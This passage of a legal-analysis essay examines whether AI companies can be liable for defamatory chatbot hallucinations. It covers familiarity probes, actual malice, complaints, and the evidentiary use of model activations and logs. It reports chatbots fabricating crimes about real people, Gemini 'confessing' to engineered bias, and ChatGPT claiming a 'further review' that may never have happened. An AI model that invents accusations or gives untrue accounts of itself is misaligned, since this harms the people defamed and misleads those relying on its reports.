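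Industry practice currently favours the companies. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the Georgia court found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care because it had worked to reduce hallucinations and had repeatedly warned about them. The post on Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it essentially sets its own industry standard. The post also raises the question of whether a company should have adopted a new or niche method that works better than the usual ones, and a familiarity probe would be such a method. As long as no major developer is known to use one against invented biographies, a company without one can say it followed normal practice.

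A plaintiff would have a much stronger case against a company that had built a detector, found that it worked and turned it off so that its chatbot would answer more questions. But the best evidence would be the company's test results and internal messages, not the model's activations.

Ignoring a risk altogether can also be evidence of negligence. Volokh noted that OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4 covered hate speech and advice on self-harm but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. OpenAI has since tested models on questions about people, so a plaintiff would find it harder to argue that the company ignored such errors entirely.

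### Could the signal count as knowledge?

A public figure would have to go further and argue that the signal amounts to knowing that the statement was false, or to recklessness, which means knowing that it was probably false. Recklessness is the more plausible argument. A journalist who accused a stranger of murder without any information would be reckless, and Adams lists fabrication among the circumstantial evidence that can support a finding of actual malice. An unfamiliar-name signal could help show that a model had made up an accusation rather than misremembered a real one.

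Failing to recognise a name is different from believing that a statement is false. Someone who has never heard of a man has no opinion about whether he is a plumber or a murderer. The model's recognition signal at the man's name is the same whichever it goes on to call him, and whether or not the statement is true. A probe that scores individual claims comes closer to measuring falsity, but a high score is only an estimate based on patterns in other answers.

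The signal is also least useful to public figures, who would need it most because they have to prove actual malice. Models usually recognise their names, so errors about them are more likely to be false associations. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 claimed that a court had found Lemley, a well-known academic, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He and his co-authors suggest that the model linked him to the subject because he has written articles about it. A familiarity probe would probably have given his name a high score. A company might even offer such a score as evidence of an honest mistake, although a model can't make one if it is incapable of malice.

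Even a clear warning inside a model would have to reach a person. Activations exist for a fraction of a second, and normally nobody sees them. The Volokh Conspiracy's post on Starbuck's complaint makes the same point about actual malice, saying that the knowledge has to be Google's, not the AI's.

That knowledge probably also has to be specific. Henderson and colleagues explain that courts have generally required knowledge of the particular claim, or wilful blindness to it. Similarly, under copyright law, a website's owner isn't liable merely for knowing that some of the videos on it probably infringe. By the same reasoning, knowing that a detector flags thousands of answers a day doesn't prove that anyone knew about a particular accusation. If a reviewer opened a flagged conversation, realised that a murder accusation was false and did nothing, the case for malice would be much stronger,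 but the evidence would be what the reviewer knew rather than the flag itself.

### A chatbot's statements about its own maker

Starbuck's complaint relies on a more unusual kind of internal evidence, alleging that Google's AI admitted to a deliberate, engineered bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another reply, in which Gemini described its "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information when prompted about Robby Starbuck".

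Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. Adams had used the same word in July but let the theory go forward. For it to work, Google's AI would have to be able to examine its own programming, learn from it that Google had designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. Adams wouldn't rule that out before seeing evidence. She left the circumstances of the supposed admission for later investigation, so her ruling doesn't establish that such statements are reliable.

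Volokh calls these admissions "red herrings" and doubts that a chatbot's statements are evidence of the facts. Google's spokesperson told reporters that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading".

There are good technical reasons to side with Volokh. A model has no information about the meetings where staff decided how to build it unless its training data or the conversation includes it. When a user complains about a series of false claims, a confession is a plausible reply whether or not it is true. ChatGPT's apology to Volokh mentioned a "further review", but that doesn't show that any review took place. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B tended to answer yes even to the much simpler question of whether it knew a name, when the name was unfamiliar to it. Gemini is far more capable, but it would still need a source of information about why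 Google designed it as it did.

Gemini's confessions of bias shouldn't count as evidence, because its denials would then have to count too, and Google could just ask it whether it was biased. Better evidence would come from examining Google's training instructions and output filters, and from testing the system on comparable activists across the political spectrum. Researchers could also look for an association between Starbuck and the Capitol riot inside the model. Finding one might explain the error, but it wouldn't show that anyone had put it there on purpose.

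### Complaints as evidence of knowledge

A complaint about a specific output avoids most of these problems. In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh tentatively argues that a company might meet the actual malice standard if it receives notice of a particular false output and refuses to act.

In his example, a man writes to the company that its chatbot is attributing quotations about him to articles that don't contain them. An employee can check this with a few searches, then add the accusation to a list used to filter answers before users see them. If the company does nothing and the chatbot repeats the claim, someone at the company already knows that it is false or probably false. The man can prove this with his letter and the later output, without examining the model.

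Volokh draws on older cases about publishers and booksellers. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*, a newspaper had access to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff, but nobody there listened to them. The Supreme Court held that purposely avoiding the truth can show actual malice. Bookshops can be liable once they know that a particular book is defamatory. As Jotwell points out in its review of Volokh's article, if notice is enough to support a public figure's claim, a private person who has given the same notice should have an even stronger case.

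The main difficulty is deciding how much a complaint covers. A chatbot may express the same accusation in many ways, so a filter would miss some versions and block some harmless answers. Volokh would therefore require only reasonable steps. According to Bot Mutiny, James Keene alleges that Google's summaries first described him as serving a life sentence, then attributed three murders to him, and later named the town where he was supposedly imprisoned. If each wording needed a separate complaint, the company could keep publishing new versions without being at fault. It seems more sensible for a complaint to cover the substance of the accusation, in this case that Keene is serving a life sentence.

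*AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* (James Madison Institute, 2025) proposes a stricter rule. The complaint would have to identify the exact prompt and output and explain why the claim is false. The user must not have suggested the accusation, the victim must show concrete harm, and the company must have failed to act within a reasonable time after the complaint. These conditions would protect companies from vague complaints, but many victims hear about an accusation from someone else and never see the prompt.

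Some complaints will also be false. Henderson and colleagues warn that people have abused the similar system for removing copyrighted material, and someone with a real conviction might try to get it hidden. Volokh would not require a company to investigate when a credible source made the accusation and the subject disputes it. He sees much less excuse for repeating a quotation that appears in no source.

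Benesch advises plaintiffs to focus on repeated errors, prior notice and a failure to correct them. This is probably the best strategy for anyone who has discovered a false claim. But it doesn't address the first false answer or help people who never learn why an employer or landlord rejected them. Negligent design could still matter in those cases, so evidence about detectors might matter too.

### Getting internal evidence into court

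The two most detailed US rulings relied on evidence other than a model's internal signals. In *Walters*, the main evidence was the chat log, the warnings and an expert's account of OpenAI's efforts. In *Starbuck*, Judge Adams considered Starbuck's letters and social media posts, and the chatbot's statements.

A company is unlikely to have stored the activations behind a disputed answer. Gemma-4-12B has 48 layers, each producing a vector of 3,840 numbers for every token. If each number takes up two bytes, the vectors for a 500-token biography would need

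$$48\times3{,}840\times2\times500\approx184\text{ million bytes}$$

The text of the biography would need only a few thousand.

Experts could usually recreate the activations by running the recorded conversation, including the original answer word for word, through the same version of the model, so the model wouldn't have to produce the false claim again. They would need the exact model weights, the full conversation, any hidden instructions and any web pages the system had retrieved. A plaintiff would have to ask the company to preserve all of this before it retired the model.

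The experts would then have to show that their probe works on that model and for that kind of claim, and how often it raises false alarms. Detector logs would be simpler and much more useful for proving what the company knew, because they could show the score the system recorded, the threshold for a warning and whether an employee opened the alert. However, logs can also contain other people's private conversations.

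All this would be expensive. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) warns that when people are sued for republishing AI output, disputes over malice and negligence often require so much evidence that even a successful defence is a financial burden. Companies would also resist making details of their models public. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) shows that sealed court records can later be opened. After the New York University clinic asked to see sealed parts of the *Walters* record, neither side objected, and the court found no privacy harm that clearly outweighed the public interest. A company would probably fight much harder over model weights. As a compromise, a neutral expert could run agreed tests on the company's own computers and report only the results.

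### Would liability discourage companies from looking?

A company may be safer without a warning system if ignored warnings can be used against it. Henderson and colleagues foresee this problem with any standard that depends on recklessness or knowledge, because developers could reduce their risk by not asking what their models output or why. Correcting errors by hand creates the same problem, since it can produce evidence that staff knew about them.

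Unreliable detectors would make the problem worse. In the earlier made-up example, about two thirds of a familiarity detector's flags were false alarms. If every flag counted as knowledge, the company would have to block all the flagged answers or risk liability for any false accusation among them, a choice it would not face without a detector.

The law limits how far a defendant can rely on deliberate ignorance. Under the definition the Supreme Court gave in a patent case, a wilfully blind defendant believes that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A company that switched off its logging after receiving complaints might fit that definition, but one that never built a detector probably wouldn't.

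Negligence law can encourage companies to test and monitor their models, because doing so is evidence of care. OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations helped it defeat Walters's lawsuit, and AEI argues that the result also rewards companies for disclosing their products' flaws. But courts could give such efforts too much weight. According to the post on Goldman's blog, the ruling implies that any steps against hallucination rule out actual malice. On that reading, a company that spent heavily on general accuracy could ignore a letter about a particular false accusation and still not be found to have acted with actual malice.

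Henderson and colleagues propose dropping the state-of-mind test for AI output. A company would be liable only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing false statements, and companies that followed agreed best practices would have legal protection. They also argue that good-faith attempts to remove false claims should not increase a company's liability. Such a rule could require developers to test detectors that read internal signals and record the results, without treating every unread alert as knowledge on the company's part.

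They also warn against making liability too broad, because a developer could avoid defamation suits by training its model to make only positive statements about people, or none at all. That would protect people from false accusations, but it could also hide true information about someone who had committed a crime.
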